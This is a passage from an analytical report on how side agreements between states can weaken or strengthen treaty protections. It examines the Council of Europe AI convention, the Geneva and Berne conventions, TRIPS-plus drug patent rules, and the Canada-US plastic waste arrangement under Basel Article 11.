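The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with other international law, including human rights law. The drafters tried to keep the national security exception narrow. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems (those with both security and civilian uses) when a government uses them for anything other than national security.

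The convention exempts research and development until a system becomes available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing face recognition on passengers in a real station could interfere with them, while a test on a closed server normally would not. Once a developer releases the system, the drafters expect it to comply with the convention in principle, including in its design.

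The rules for private companies depend partly on each party's choice. When a government or its contractor uses AI, the convention applies in full. For other private activity, a party must address the risks, either by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the drafters say can include voluntary ones. Overheid.nl lists three declarations on this point. Norway will apply the main chapters, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

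Parties may change these declarations at any time, so a government that wants looser rules for its companies may not need a side agreement. Two governments could amend their declarations in the same week without making any agreement that other parties could examine. They could legally move from binding rules to voluntary ones. They would still have to address private-sector risks in line with the convention's purpose, and Article 3 forbids them to derogate from their other human rights obligations when they do so.

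For these reasons, a side agreement on frontier models might fall entirely outside the convention. Suppose two governments agree to test a company's new model before its release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They also agree to keep the results secret, and one promises to sell the other advanced chips. The research exemption probably covers the tests because they take place before release. If a security agency runs them, the national security exception may also apply. The chip sale is trade in hardware, and the drafters did not set out to regulate the economic side of AI.

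The secrecy clause is the part of a bilateral agreement most likely to conflict with the convention. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange useful information about significant effects on human rights, including risks that emerge in research, and the research exemption does not remove this duty. But parties must exchange this information only "as appropriate", and two governments could plausibly argue that sharing instructions for a biological weapon is not appropriate.

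Once the company releases its model, the research exemption ends and the convention applies. A successful attack with a biological weapon would affect the right to life, so there is a good argument that Article 16 then requires some assessment of the danger. How strict that requirement is depends on what each party has declared about private companies. A promise between the two governments not to delay each other's models would be hard to challenge if one of them had opted for voluntary measures.

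### Enforcement

Enforcement starts at the national level. Article 26 requires every party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with enough powers, expertise and money. The drafters allow this body to sit inside a government department that already supervises AI, as long as it keeps a sufficient distance from those it oversees. How well this works will vary by country, and a body inside the ministry that negotiated a side agreement would find it awkward to criticise that agreement.

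At the international level, parties must report on how they are implementing the convention within two years of joining and periodically after that. If the convention entered into force on 1 February 2027, the first reports would be due by 1 February 2029. Article 24 does not expressly require parties to list their side agreements, though they could add this requirement when they settle the format of the reports.

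The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, in which every party has a seat. The Conference has no fixed schedule, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary or when a majority of parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers requests a meeting. It can recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes. Its recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expect parties to take them into account in good faith. The Conference could help address the gap in Article 27(1) by recommending that parties notify it of every new side agreement.

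A party that objects to a side agreement can negotiate with the two states that made it or, if they agree, use another peaceful means of settling the dispute. The Budapest Convention is similar, but it names arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options. Neither treaty's disputes clause requires a state to go before a tribunal against its will.

Individuals may have more success, because they can complain to a national authority under Article 14, and people in Council of Europe countries can eventually take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights and cannot enforce the AI convention. But Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles can guide the development of human rights standards, so they might indirectly influence the court's judgments. The court cannot hear cases against Canada, Japan or the United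 States.

The convention is stricter about reservations, the exceptions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. It allows only one, for federal states whose regions control some of the relevant law. A party therefore cannot exempt itself from risk assessment when it ratifies, though it can leave the convention with a little over three months' notice.

The chance that a deliberate breach will be discovered therefore depends mostly on national bodies and complaints, and the main consequence is damage to the government's reputation. Both can deter a government in a country with strong courts and a free press, but a state without them has little to fear from the convention.

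### A jointly bought benefits system

Suppose the convention is in force, and parties A and B jointly buy an AI system that checks housing benefit claims for fraud. To save six months, they sign a treaty under which neither will carry out a risk assessment. The system handles 400,000 claims a year and wrongly stops payment on 1% of them, or 4,000 claims.

The convention clearly covers this purchase. Public authorities will use the system, and the drafters specifically mention public procurement. None of the exclusions applies, because the system is already in use and is unrelated to defence or national security.

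A and B's complete exemption does not satisfy Article 16, although they have one reasonable argument for it. The article requires each party to have "measures" for assessing risk, but these may vary with the severity and probability of harm, and the drafters accept that a party may concentrate on certain categories of system. A and B would probably have complied if they had exempted only software that books meeting rooms. But they cannot adjust an assessment to the severity of a risk they have never examined, and the drafters name the distribution of welfare benefits as a setting where AI can do harm. A single joint assessment would save both countries time and could satisfy Article 16.

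Skipping the assessment also makes it harder to comply with other articles, such as Article 14, which entitles affected people to enough information to contest a decision. If nobody has examined how often the system makes mistakes or which claimants it tends to flag, a family that loses its benefit will struggle to show what went wrong.

A and B cannot rely on Article 22, because their side agreement reduces protection, or on Article 27(1), because the agreement came after the convention. Under Article 41, the exemption would most likely fail for the same reason as the skipped visa checks in the previous section. A third party, C, loses nothing, but the claimants lose protection that the treaty is meant to give them.

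If A and B had made the agreement before the convention took effect, they could invoke Article 27(1), but they would still have to apply the agreement consistently with the convention's purpose. A blanket exemption for a system that can take away people's housing money would probably fail this test too.

C is unlikely to do much about it, because its own citizens are unaffected and a complaint would hurt its relations with two governments. A's oversight body could act sooner, and so could a claimant who complains to a national authority or goes to court. If A's body lacks staff and its courts are slow, the system could run for years before the agreement appears in a report to the Conference, if it ever does.

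The result would be less certain with a different buyer. If two private banks bought a similar system to screen loan applicants, A's and B's declarations on private companies would largely determine what they had to do. If the two intelligence services bought it to look for foreign agents, A and B would not have to apply the convention to that use.

### Arguments over the flexible text

The flexibility was deliberate, and Stoyanova traces it to a feasibility study that a Council of Europe committee published in December 2020. The study listed three advantages of a framework convention over a more detailed treaty: precise duties might be premature while the technology was still changing, more states would be willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The drafters add that parties have very different legal systems and are best placed to choose their own methods.

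Stoyanova partly defends the result. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the convention does not sort systems into risk categories, but she argues that this is because it is more abstract, and that its duties are not necessarily weaker for that reason. Human rights law can supply some of the missing detail. For example, a court deciding whether a benefits system discriminates can draw on decades of discrimination case law.

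She is more critical of the drafting process. After comparing the published drafts and other negotiating documents, she concludes that the level of protection fell, partly because the drafters chose in the end to regulate private actors only indirectly. The published records do not show which governments wanted this, because the drafting group met in confidence. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had asked for an instrument addressed to all stakeholders, with mechanisms to ensure its implementation, but it still warmly welcomed the final draft.

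Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of human rights in AI without having to change much at home.

The record since 2024 gives some support to both sides. The prediction that general duties would attract states looks right for signatures, since the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom all signed. It looks much weaker for ratifications, with only one in over two years. The slow pace may have more to do with parliamentary timetables than with the text, and a stricter treaty might have attracted fewer signatures. But the flexibility has already weakened the rules on private companies, and the treaty is not yet in force.

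The parties could later add a no-derogation clause, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a single government could block the change. The preamble also allows for supplementary instruments. A separate protocol could contain such a clause without unanimous support, although it would bind only the states that joined it.

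## The Geneva and Berne Conventions: agreements that may only add protection

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 expressly ban side agreements that reduce protection, while the Council of Europe's AI convention has no such ban. The Geneva Conventions protect people at an enemy's mercy in war: wounded soldiers on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Article 6 of the first three Conventions and Article 7 of the fourth cover side agreements, which they call "special agreements".

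The article lets parties make a special agreement on any matter they think suitable. For example, two enemies could agree to move prisoners from camps to a neutral country. But no special agreement may "adversely affect the situation" of protected people or "restrict the rights" that the Convention gives them. Parties can therefore use these agreements to add to the Convention's protections but not to reduce them.

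International law professor Robert Kolb's *Cross-Linkages between Non-Adverse Derogation and Non-Renunciation of Rights in Modern IHL* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives an early example of a permissible agreement. During the Spanish Civil War, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) persuaded both sides to treat their captives as prisoners of war, although the treaties of the time did not cover civil wars.

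A special agreement needs no signature or ratification. It can be an exchange of letters, a provision in an armistice, or a spoken promise passed on by a neutral intermediary. Two governments would therefore struggle to argue that their deal was too informal for the clause to apply.

### French prisoners in Germany

Much of the early law on prisoners grew out of side agreements. In the First World War, the warring states found the 1907 rules inadequate and negotiated many agreements of their own, including one between Britain and Germany in July 1918. States drew heavily on these agreements when they wrote the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. Its Article 83 left belligerents free to make special agreements on any question, with no express minimum level of protection.

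After defeating France in June 1940, Germany held well over a million French soldiers and negotiated about them with the Vichy government, the French regime that collaborated with it. Kolb names two agreements, of 16 November 1940 and April 1943, after which French prisoners went on "leave of captivity" and became civilian workers. Germany was short of labour, and the offer included material advantages, so a prisoner might well have thought it an improvement. But the men who accepted lost the ICRC's visits and collective relief shipments. Some wartime agreements also removed the ban on work connected with military operations, or the safeguards that applied when a camp punished a prisoner. According to Kolb, the Allies also agreed with Marshal Badoglio's Italian government to reduce prisoners' rights.

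A prisoner's own government would normally object to an agreement like this, but here it was one of the two signatories. The next party that could have objected was the protecting power, a neutral state that looks after the interests of one side's nationals in enemy territory. The United States had done this for France. According to the State Department's *Protection by the United States of interests of belligerent powers*, the Vichy government took over the protection of French prisoners itself in November 1940, which made it responsible for defending the rights it was bargaining away.

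The ICRC had no power to block an agreement between two governments, and it lost access to the men who became civilian workers. Britain was a party to the 1929 convention, but it was at war with Germany and had no diplomatic relations with it. The prisoners could not refuse a collective arrangement, and those who accepted the offer could not easily foresee its drawbacks.

A court considered the matter only after the war, when managers of the arms maker Krupp, on trial for using French prisoners in weapons production, claimed that the Vichy government had agreed to it. In 1948 the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court, held that any such agreement was void because it was contrary to good morals. The judges pointed out that Free French forces were still fighting Germany at the time and that most people in occupied France sympathised with Germany's opponents. They therefore saw no need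 to decide whether the Vichy government had been lawful.

The ruling goes further than modern treaty law usually does. Immorality is not among the Vienna Convention's grounds for invalidity, so to void the agreement, a court today would have to find that it conflicted with a peremptory norm. Kolb considers the Geneva protections close to peremptory norms because no agreement can reduce them. The ruling came three years after the war, too late to help the prisoners while they were in the factories.

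### How the 1949 conference closed the gap

The ICRC argued that the 1929 text, read in light of its purpose, had never permitted such agreements. To remove any doubt, it proposed an explicit ban. At a meeting of government experts in 1947, some objected that the ban would restrict state sovereignty too much and that it would often be difficult to tell in advance whether an agreement would harm prisoners. Britain raised these points again at the diplomatic conference of 1949, but a large majority voted for the ban.

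The second objection was sound, and it explains why the clause has two tests. The harm from the French agreements became obvious only later, so a ban on agreements that "adversely affect" prisoners might not have stopped them in time. The drafters therefore added the words about restricting rights. Whether an agreement removes a right is usually clear from its text when states make it. In the French case, the loss of inspections would have been enough to rule out the agreements, without anyone having to predict how the men would fare in the factories.

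The conference also rejected a proposal to protect only "fundamental" rights. Delegates reasoned that the Conventions already set a minimum and that the fundamental parts were hard to separate from the rest. The ban therefore covers nearly every rule in the Conventions, including those on inspections and the red cross emblem. It would forbid two armies from agreeing to ignore the emblem on ambulances, even though that rule gives wounded soldiers no direct right.

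Two governments could still get around the ban by agreeing to let each prisoner give up his rights. Another article, numbered 7 in the first three Conventions and 8 in the fourth, therefore provides that protected people may "in no circumstances" renounce their rights. The ICRC's draft had banned only renunciation under pressure. The conference banned all renunciation, partly because, as the Norwegian delegate in particular argued, a prisoner can hardly ever prove that a guard pressured him.

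Some delegates disliked denying people a choice, but the conference accepted that the rule would be harsh on a few individuals because it feared that exceptions for them would expose many more prisoners to pressure. The Conventions do contain narrow exceptions. As Kolb notes, a prisoner of war may volunteer for dangerous work, so two states could presumably agree on how to organise it.

The drafters also considered how long an improvement should last. The armistice of November 1918 had cancelled the wartime agreements on prisoners, and prisoners still waiting to go home lost the better treatment those agreements had given them. Under the 1949 clause, protected people keep the benefit of a special agreement for as long as the Convention applies to them, unless that agreement or a later one expressly provides otherwise. States can withdraw the extra protection, but they cannot reduce protection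 below the Convention's standard.

Enforcement is weaker than the wording. If both governments want to break the clause, prisoners still depend on outsiders. Neutral bodies can refuse to recognise an unlawful agreement, and third states can protest. Officials may also fear prosecution after the war. The 1949 Conventions deal with one part of the French problem by forbidding states to bargain away the rules on protecting powers when military events, such as an occupation, have limited one side's freedom to negotiate. None of this guarantees that anyone will act in time, but because the text is clear, objectors at least don't have to argue about what the law is.

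### When fewer rights might mean better treatment

The strict test can produce bad results. Kolb imagines a war in which guards punish prisoners after every inspection for what the prisoners may have told the inspectors. The two governments cannot control the guards, so they agree to stop visits by the protecting power while ICRC visits continue. The agreement removes a right, but it might reduce the prisoners' suffering.

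On a literal reading, the Convention forbids this agreement because failing either test is enough. Kolb thinks an interpreter who gave more weight to the purpose of protection could allow it in exceptional circumstances. The danger is that a government that wanted to keep inspectors out could make the same argument.

Something similar happened in the Falklands War of 1982. The Third Convention requires camps to be on land, but the islands had too little suitable shelter, so Britain proposed moving Argentine prisoners to ships. Following the rule literally would have left them worse off. The move was temporary, and the ICRC delegates who visited the prisoners on board considered it compatible with the Convention.

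The ICRC's 1960 commentary, which Kolb quotes, offers a sensible compromise for cases where changed circumstances make a rule harmful to the people it protects. The states may not decide by themselves to depart from the rule, but neutral organisations that look after the prisoners would give their opinion and could tolerate the departure. If this procedure had existed in 1940, Germany and Vichy would have had to convince the ICRC that prisoners were better off without its visits.

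### Berne: more rights for authors

The *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1886) sets minimum copyright standards for its members. Article 20 lets them make special agreements that give authors "more extensive rights" than the convention does, or that contain other provisions "not contrary" to it. The second kind of agreement covers practical matters, such as a shared office for handling royalties.

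The Berne Convention generally requires copyright to last for the author's life plus 50 years. Two members may agree on life plus 70 years between themselves, but not on life plus 30. If an author died in 2000, the minimum would protect her books until the end of 2050, and the 70-year agreement would protect them until the end of 2070. It takes no expertise to see that the longer term is better for the author and her heirs.

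Article 20 also applies the same conditions to agreements that already existed, so it is stricter on them than the AI convention is. An earlier copyright agreement that gave authors fewer rights would not remain in force just because it served Berne's general aims.

The clause has allowed new standards to develop without every member's consent. In 1996 a conference at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted a treaty on copyright in digital works. Article 1 of the WIPO (1996) Copyright Treaty describes it as a special agreement under Berne's Article 20. States could join when they were ready, and more than 100 have. A permitted-improvement clause can therefore support agreements among many states as well as bilateral ones.

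The treaty's preamble also recognises a need to balance authors' rights against the public interest, particularly in education, research and access to information. The test in Article 20 is whether authors gain, not whether that balance is kept, so a school that must pay for another 20 years to copy a poem cannot use the article to object.

### TRIPS and longer drug monopolies

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and has a similar clause. Under Article 1.1, members may, but need not, adopt "more extensive protection" than TRIPS requires, as long as it does not contravene the agreement. Unlike the Berne clause, Article 1.1 does not specify who must benefit.

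Many governments have since accepted such an obligation in bilateral and regional trade deals. The Global Development Policy Center (2019) reports that these "TRIPS-plus" provisions have proliferated since the WTO was created. Infojustice's *Network for the Empirical Study of TRIPS+ Intellectual Property* presents political scientist Jean-Frédéric Morin's dataset of 90 types of intellectual property provision in 126 agreements signed between 1991 and 2016. The provisions vary considerably, even among like-minded countries.

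Two provisions matter especially for medicines. A *patent term extension* adds time to the 20 years that TRIPS requires, usually to compensate a company for slow approval of its patent or drug. *Data exclusivity* stops a maker of generic drugs (cheaper copies) from relying on the original company's clinical trials to get its own product approved. The generic maker must then either wait or repeat the trials, and repeating them would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. Data exclusivity can delay a generic even when the drug has no patent.

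In a hypothetical case, a company files for a patent in 2010 and begins selling its drug in 2020. Under the TRIPS minimum, the patent lasts until 2030, but a trade deal extends it to 2035. The drug costs $1,000 per patient a year under patent and $200 once generics arrive. A health ministry with a fixed budget of $2 million a year can treat 2,000 patients under patent and 10,000 with generics. The extension therefore leaves 8,000 people untreated in each of the five additional years.

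The trade deal still complies with Article 1.1, because a 25-year patent is more extensive protection than a 20-year one. It breaks no TRIPS minimum that the ministry's patients could cite. TRIPS allows governments, subject to conditions, to license a generic maker without the patent owner's consent, but does not require them to. A country that promises to use this power less often gives up some freedom but still meets the TRIPS minimums.

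Other WTO members have little reason to object either. Under TRIPS, a country that gives an advantage to one member's nationals must generally give it to the nationals of every other member, with no exception for new trade deals. If Jordan lengthens patent terms to satisfy the United States, Swiss drug companies benefit too. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention would not help the patients much, because its test on rights protects the other parties to the treaty.

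### Evidence on prices and access

*What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*, a systematic review, includes a forecast for Canada. In 2011, while Canada and the European Union were negotiating a trade agreement, the economists Paul Grootendorst and Aidan Hollis modelled how its proposed drug provisions would affect public and private health spending. They estimated how much longer top-selling drugs would be free of generic competition and put the resulting cost to Canadians at about 2.8 billion Canadian dollars a year.

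The real cost is probably well below that forecast, because the model assumed that Canada would accept the European proposals, and the final agreement allowed Canada to limit the additional protection to two years. Canada's generic drug industry also commissioned the work, which is another reason for caution. There is less doubt that stronger protection raises costs. According to Infojustice, the review found that stronger drug monopolies under TRIPS-plus rules were generally associated with higher prices, later availability and higher costs to consumers and governments.

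Most of the studies in the review examined types of provision rather than particular trade agreements, so it is harder to attribute harm to any one deal. The evidence for poorer countries is also thin. A separate search for quantitative studies of trade treaties and medicines in low- and middle-income countries found 744 titles, of which only 14 qualified. Seven of those were forecasts, and seven measured what had happened after a treaty.

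Defenders of the provisions reply that patients need new drugs as well as cheap ones. They argue that longer monopolies increase the expected return on research, and that a company may not launch a drug in a country where copies will appear immediately. Some evidence supports the second claim. Margaret Kyle and Yi Qian compared launches, prices and sales in 59 countries as TRIPS patent rules took effect, and found that a drug without a patent was unlikely to reach a market. Patented drugs cost more but also sold more. Ernst Berndt and Iain Cockburn studied 184 drugs approved in the United States between 2000 and 2009, and found that new drugs took longer to reach India, where patent protection was weaker, than Germany or the United States.

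This is a serious argument against abolishing drug patents, but a weaker one for extending them. Kyle and Qian mainly compared drugs with and without patents, whereas a TRIPS-plus deal often adds a few years to an existing patent. An extension cannot speed up the launch of a drug that is already on sale, though the prospect of extra years might persuade a company to launch its next drug in a small market. Whether patients gain overall probably depends on the country. A poor country adds little to the world's research budget, but its patients face higher prices immediately.

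Governments have partly accepted this point. In 2007 the United States revised pending trade deals with Peru, Colombia and Panama to make patent extensions for medicines optional. It would have had no reason to soften the requirement if longer protection had been an improvement for everyone.

### Deciding what counts as "higher"

The Geneva clause works because it protects one group of people, who gain from stricter rules and lose from weaker ones. More food or more frequent inspections are better for prisoners, and the detaining state bears the burden. In patent law, every extra right for an inventor restricts somebody else, so "more protection" has no meaning until the drafters say whose protection they want to increase.

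Naming a beneficiary, as Berne does with authors, tells a tribunal whose position to examine, but a treaty can name several beneficiaries with competing interests. The parallel clause in the Rome Convention of 1961, Article 22, covers performers, record producers and broadcasters. If two states gave broadcasters a new right to reuse recordings without asking the performers, the broadcasters' more extensive rights would reduce the performers' control. The two states would have to show that the performers' remaining rights still met the convention's minimum.

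TRIPS could have handled medicines in the same way. Its Article 7 lists the mutual advantage of producers and users of technology as an aim, but sets no minimum for users. If the agreement had guaranteed that generics could enter the market on the day a 20-year patent expired, a side agreement that extended the patent by five years would have broken that guarantee. Drug companies would have objected, and the negotiations might have failed. But governments would have had to settle the conflict openly in the multilateral talks, where poorer countries could bargain together, before any of them negotiated alone with the United States or the EU.

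Drafters also have to decide whether a gain on one point can make up for a loss on another. The Geneva Conventions don't allow this, which makes the clause easy to apply but occasionally leads to bad results like the one Britain avoided in the Falklands. A treaty that allows such trades needs a common unit for comparing gains and losses, such as the number of patients treated, and someone other than the two signatories to make the comparison. Drafters of an AI safety agreement would also have to define how to measure whether a standard is "higher" before a one-way clause could work.

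## The Basel Convention: waste agreements judged by equivalence

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international trade in hazardous waste. Its equivalence test allows side agreements only if their protection is no weaker than the treaty's. The Geneva and Berne clauses deal with agreements between parties, but Basel's also covers agreements with non-parties. The convention entered into force on 5 May 1992 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations. The most important state outside it is the United States, which has never ratified it.

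### Consent before export

Suppose a Canadian company wants to send drums of used solvent to Germany. Under the convention, whose current text appears in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, Canada must send written notice to Germany and every country on the route. Germany may consent, refuse or ask for more information. Even if Germany doesn't reply, the drums cannot leave Canada until it has consented in writing and confirmed that a contract exists for their environmentally sound management.

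A document travels with the drums, and the German disposal company must report their arrival and, later, their disposal. If the contract cannot be completed and nobody finds an environmentally sound alternative, Canada must ensure that the exporter takes the drums back, normally within 90 days. Canada must also block the shipment if it has reason to believe the German company will not handle the waste in an environmentally sound way, even if Germany has agreed to take it.

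This procedure, known as prior informed consent, also covers some less dangerous "other wastes", such as household rubbish. Companies could easily avoid it by trading through a country that had not joined, so Article 4(5) bars parties from allowing controlled waste to be exported to non-parties or imported from them. The ban also gives states outside the convention a reason to join.

### The two tests in Article 11

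Article 11 makes an exception to the ban. Parties may make "agreements or arrangements" on waste shipments with each other or with non-parties, but the conditions depend on when the agreement is made.

An agreement made after a state joins must not derogate from the environmentally sound management that the convention requires. Its provisions must also be "not less environmentally sound" than the convention's own, with particular regard to the interests of developing countries. An agreement made before the state joined only has to be "compatible" with that management.

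The first test compares provisions, so a lawyer can check what replaces each of the convention's controls in the side agreement. The second depends more on the outcome, so an older agreement with quite different procedures might pass it. The drafting is untidy because the sentence containing "compatible" seems to refer to newer agreements as well, which would then have to pass both tests.

Both tests rely on the term "environmentally sound management", which the Convention defines loosely as taking "all practicable steps" to ensure that the handling of waste protects human health and the environment. Soundness is harder to compare than the length of a copyright, since two engineers might well disagree about whether a particular incinerator is sound.

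Parties must notify the convention's Secretariat of both kinds of agreement. Unlike Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, Article 11 does not require advance notice, so a government can sign first and tell the other parties later.

The word "arrangements" extends the clause to non-binding documents, but it also lets two governments argue that a document with no legal force qualifies for the exception.

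### The 1986 agreement on hazardous waste

The United States and Canada signed an agreement on hazardous waste in October 1986, before the Basel Convention existed. The consolidated text in the Government of Canada's *Transboundary movement of hazardous waste agreement* has a consent procedure similar to Basel's. The exporting country notifies the importing country, which has 30 days to consent, object or set conditions. The exporting country must readmit any shipment the importing country returns, and the two governments cooperate on spot checks.

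The main difference is that Basel blocks a shipment if the importing country does not reply, whereas the 1986 agreement treats 30 days of silence as no objection and lets the waste through, even if no official has read the notice. The 1986 rule has a practical justification, since an unanswered notice could otherwise hold up a safe shipment. *Summary of the 15th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Ripley, 2026) reports that, at a Basel working group meeting in June 2026, African governments asked for guidance on tacit consent and on what counts as a failure to respond.

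In a legal opinion that Recycling Today summarises, David Azoulay and Nathaniel Eisen of the Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a legal advocacy group, found other faults in the 1986 agreement. It requires less information from exporters than Basel does and lets them keep some of it confidential. It also contains no duty to produce less hazardous waste or to treat it at home where possible. The two lawyers consider the agreement insufficient under Article 11. However, because it dates from 1986, it has to pass only the compatibility test, and it does give the importing country a chance to refuse shipments.

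In 1992 the two governments added municipal waste to the agreement. They did so to keep it consistent with Basel's list of "other wastes", according to an archived Canadian page, *Canada-U.S.A Agreement on the Transboundary Movement of Hazardous Waste*. When Basel's members extended the list again, to plastics, the two governments responded differently.

### Plastic scrap and the 2020 arrangement

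In 2019 Basel's members agreed to bring most plastic waste under the convention from 1 January 2021. BAN, EIA and GAIA's *Bridging the Basel Convention Gaps with the Future Plastics Treaty* (2023), a report by three environmental groups, explains the new categories. Hazardous plastic waste needs consent, as does plastic that is mixed, contaminated or bound for an incinerator or landfill. Sorted plastic for recycling can still move without consent if it is "almost free from contamination".

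The convention does not specify how much contamination "almost" allows. The European Union allows up to 2% in exports and 6% in shipments between its members. A Californian study in 2016 found 14.1% contamination in bales of drinks bottles from households and small businesses, so those bales would need consent under either European limit.

Without a new side agreement, Canada would have had to stop trading mixed plastic with the United States. Both countries already followed waste rules from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, and such rules can serve as an Article 11 agreement. But the United States objected to the new plastic categories, and the OECD adopted only the hazardous one. The 1986 agreement did not cover mixed plastic for recycling either, because it covers municipal waste only if the waste is going to final disposal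 or to an incinerator that recovers energy.

Canada and the United States signed a side agreement on plastic waste in October 2020. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian official later told members of parliament that Canada had needed the agreement before it could accept the plastics amendments, which it did on 29 December. Canada might otherwise have stayed out of the new rules, so in this respect the side agreement may have helped the common standard.

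The text that the Government of Canada published is about a page long and covers all non-hazardous waste that the OECD rules and the 1986 agreement leave out. Each government confirms that it has measures for environmentally sound management and intends to keep them. Shipments are subject only to the controls "normally applied in commercial transactions". A single sentence describes the text as an Article 11 arrangement and as imposing no legal obligations.

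| | Basel Convention, between parties | 1986 agreement | 2020 arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before shipment | Required | Required | None |
| Importing country does not reply | Shipment cannot leave | Shipment may leave after 30 days | No reply needed |
| Tracking | Document from departure to disposal | Shipping manifest or, for municipal waste, an alternative | Ordinary commercial controls |
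| Returned waste | Exporting country must ensure its return if no sound alternative exists | Exporting country must readmit it | No provision |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Non-binding |

Resource Recycling (2020) reported that an American recycling association told its members the arrangement would let bales of mixed plastic cross the border as before, while the bales would face tight controls elsewhere. A Canadian company that sold the same bale to Malaysia would need Malaysia's written consent.

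### The case against the arrangement

Azoulay and Eisen accept that an Article 11 agreement can reach Basel's level of protection by other means, but they argue that it cannot free a party entirely from a core obligation of the convention, for instance by allowing free trade in waste that the convention controls. They object that the arrangement is not binding and has no notice-and-consent system, tracking or reporting. They also point out that the governments could have added mixed plastic to the 1986 agreement, which has a consent procedure, but instead wrote a new text without one.

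They conclude that the arrangement is invalid under Article 11. Invalid here means that the arrangement does not qualify for the exception, not that it is void. The ban on trade with non-parties therefore still applies, and Canada breaches it whenever it lets mixed plastic cross the border. Canada could not plead a conflicting duty to the United States, because the arrangement creates none.

Jim Puckett of the Basel Action Network, a campaign group, also warned in *Greens say U.S.-Canada plastic shipping violates treaty* (Wallace, 2020) that Canadian plastic could easily reach an American broker who would ship it to a dump in Thailand. Thailand would break the convention by allowing the import, but the United States would not break it by allowing the export. If this happens often, the arrangement does badly against Article 11's requirement to take developing countries' interests into account.

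### The governments' answer

Canada's environment ministry replied that the arrangement was environmentally sound and in line with the amended convention. It argued that trade with the United States gives recyclers in both countries more material, supports investment in recycling plants and keeps plastic out of landfills. According to openparliament.ca, the government told Parliament in March 2021 that a non-binding instrument can satisfy the convention. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed that the arrangement was not binding but said it contained "various commitments" on sound management.

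The Government of Canada's *Canada-US Arrangement on non-hazardous waste and scrap* (2023) states that the arrangement excludes Canadian waste that only passes through the United States on its way to a Basel party. Such waste may need a Canadian export permit. The exclusion covers a shipment whose papers list Thailand as the destination from the start. It less clearly covers Puckett's example, in which an American broker buys the plastic first and finds a buyer in Thailand afterwards.

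Canada has a strong argument about the form of the document, since Article 11 mentions arrangements as well as agreements. Its argument on the first part of the test is also reasonable. Prior consent protects countries that might receive waste they cannot handle, but the United States has its own landfills, recyclers and regulators. A shipment from Ontario to Michigan may be no riskier than one from Ontario to Quebec.

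The requirement that the arrangement's provisions be "not less environmentally sound" is much harder to meet. It appears in the arrangement's preamble, but Canada cites only the duty not to detract from sound management when publicly explaining why the arrangement is compatible with Basel. A statement that two governments intend to maintain their existing measures is hardly equivalent to notice, written consent and tracking, so the environmental lawyers have the better argument here. Whether the waste was soundly managed is a separate question that depends on evidence from both sides of the border.

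### Notification without a ruling

No convention body appears to have ruled on the arrangement. The three environmental groups wrote in 2023 that no such body had the power to examine whether an Article 11 agreement is valid. The Conference of the Parties, in which all the parties meet, comes closest to having that power. The convention instructs it to consider further action in light of experience with these agreements, but does not require it to approve them. The Conference dealt with draft guidance on such agreements at its sixth meeting, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The Basel Convention Secretariat's *Bilateral, Multilateral and Regional Agreements and Arrangements* reminds parties to give notice of their agreements but does not mention any assessment of what they send.

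Notification is supposed to let others see what two states have agreed, but in this case much of the publicity came from outside the treaty. Puckett first heard of the arrangement on a call with the US Department of Commerce on 18 November 2020, about three weeks after the signing. The recycling association had known about it before the negotiations ended. The full text came out only in December, after environmental groups in both countries had pressed for it, which was too late for other Basel parties to object before the signing.

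Canada could therefore decide for itself whether its arrangement was equivalent, and it had an obvious interest in finding that it was. Few other parties had a reason to challenge that decision. Germany, for example, loses nothing when plastic waste crosses from Ontario to Michigan. In terms of the calculation at the start, discovery was likely once the text was public, but the penalty was little more than criticism.

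Other governments have used the exception in similar ways. The EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area (Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) relied on Article 11 for looser rules among themselves. According to CIEL's opinion, these rules let some plastics that need consent under Basel, including PVC, move freely between member states. Mexico wrote to the Basel Action Network that it could trade mixed plastic without Basel's controls because it and the United States both belonged to the OECD, although the OECD had never adopted that category. All these governments would have been part of the Conference ruling on Canada, and a strict ruling would have raised questions about their own use of the exception.

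Such agreements reduce the main penalty the United States faces for staying out of the convention. EPA's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste* lists bilateral agreements with Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines. If these agreements matched Basel's controls, the United States would be following the convention's rules with those partners without having joined. Weaker agreements would give it access to those partners' markets on easier terms than a party gets, and less reason to ratify. A party to an AI convention could use the same route by selling chips to a non-party and judging the buyer's safeguards itself.

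GAIA's *Comments on the Basel Convention plastic waste amendments* (2026) again described Article 11 agreements as loopholes for evading the amendments. At the working group meeting that June, delegates considered a proposal from Switzerland and six other countries for further work on preventing plastic waste and on protecting people from the trade in it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, several Gulf states and the United States, which attended as a non-party, opposed the proposal, arguing that it was outside the convention's mandate and would prejudge talks on a separate plastics treaty. As a compromise, delegates took note of the comments they had received on the amendments and asked the Secretariat to compile a list of existing activities on plastic waste. The proposal did not concern Canada's arrangement, but a body that cannot agree to discuss plastic waste in detail is unlikely to rule on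 a side agreement about it.

### What happened to the plastic

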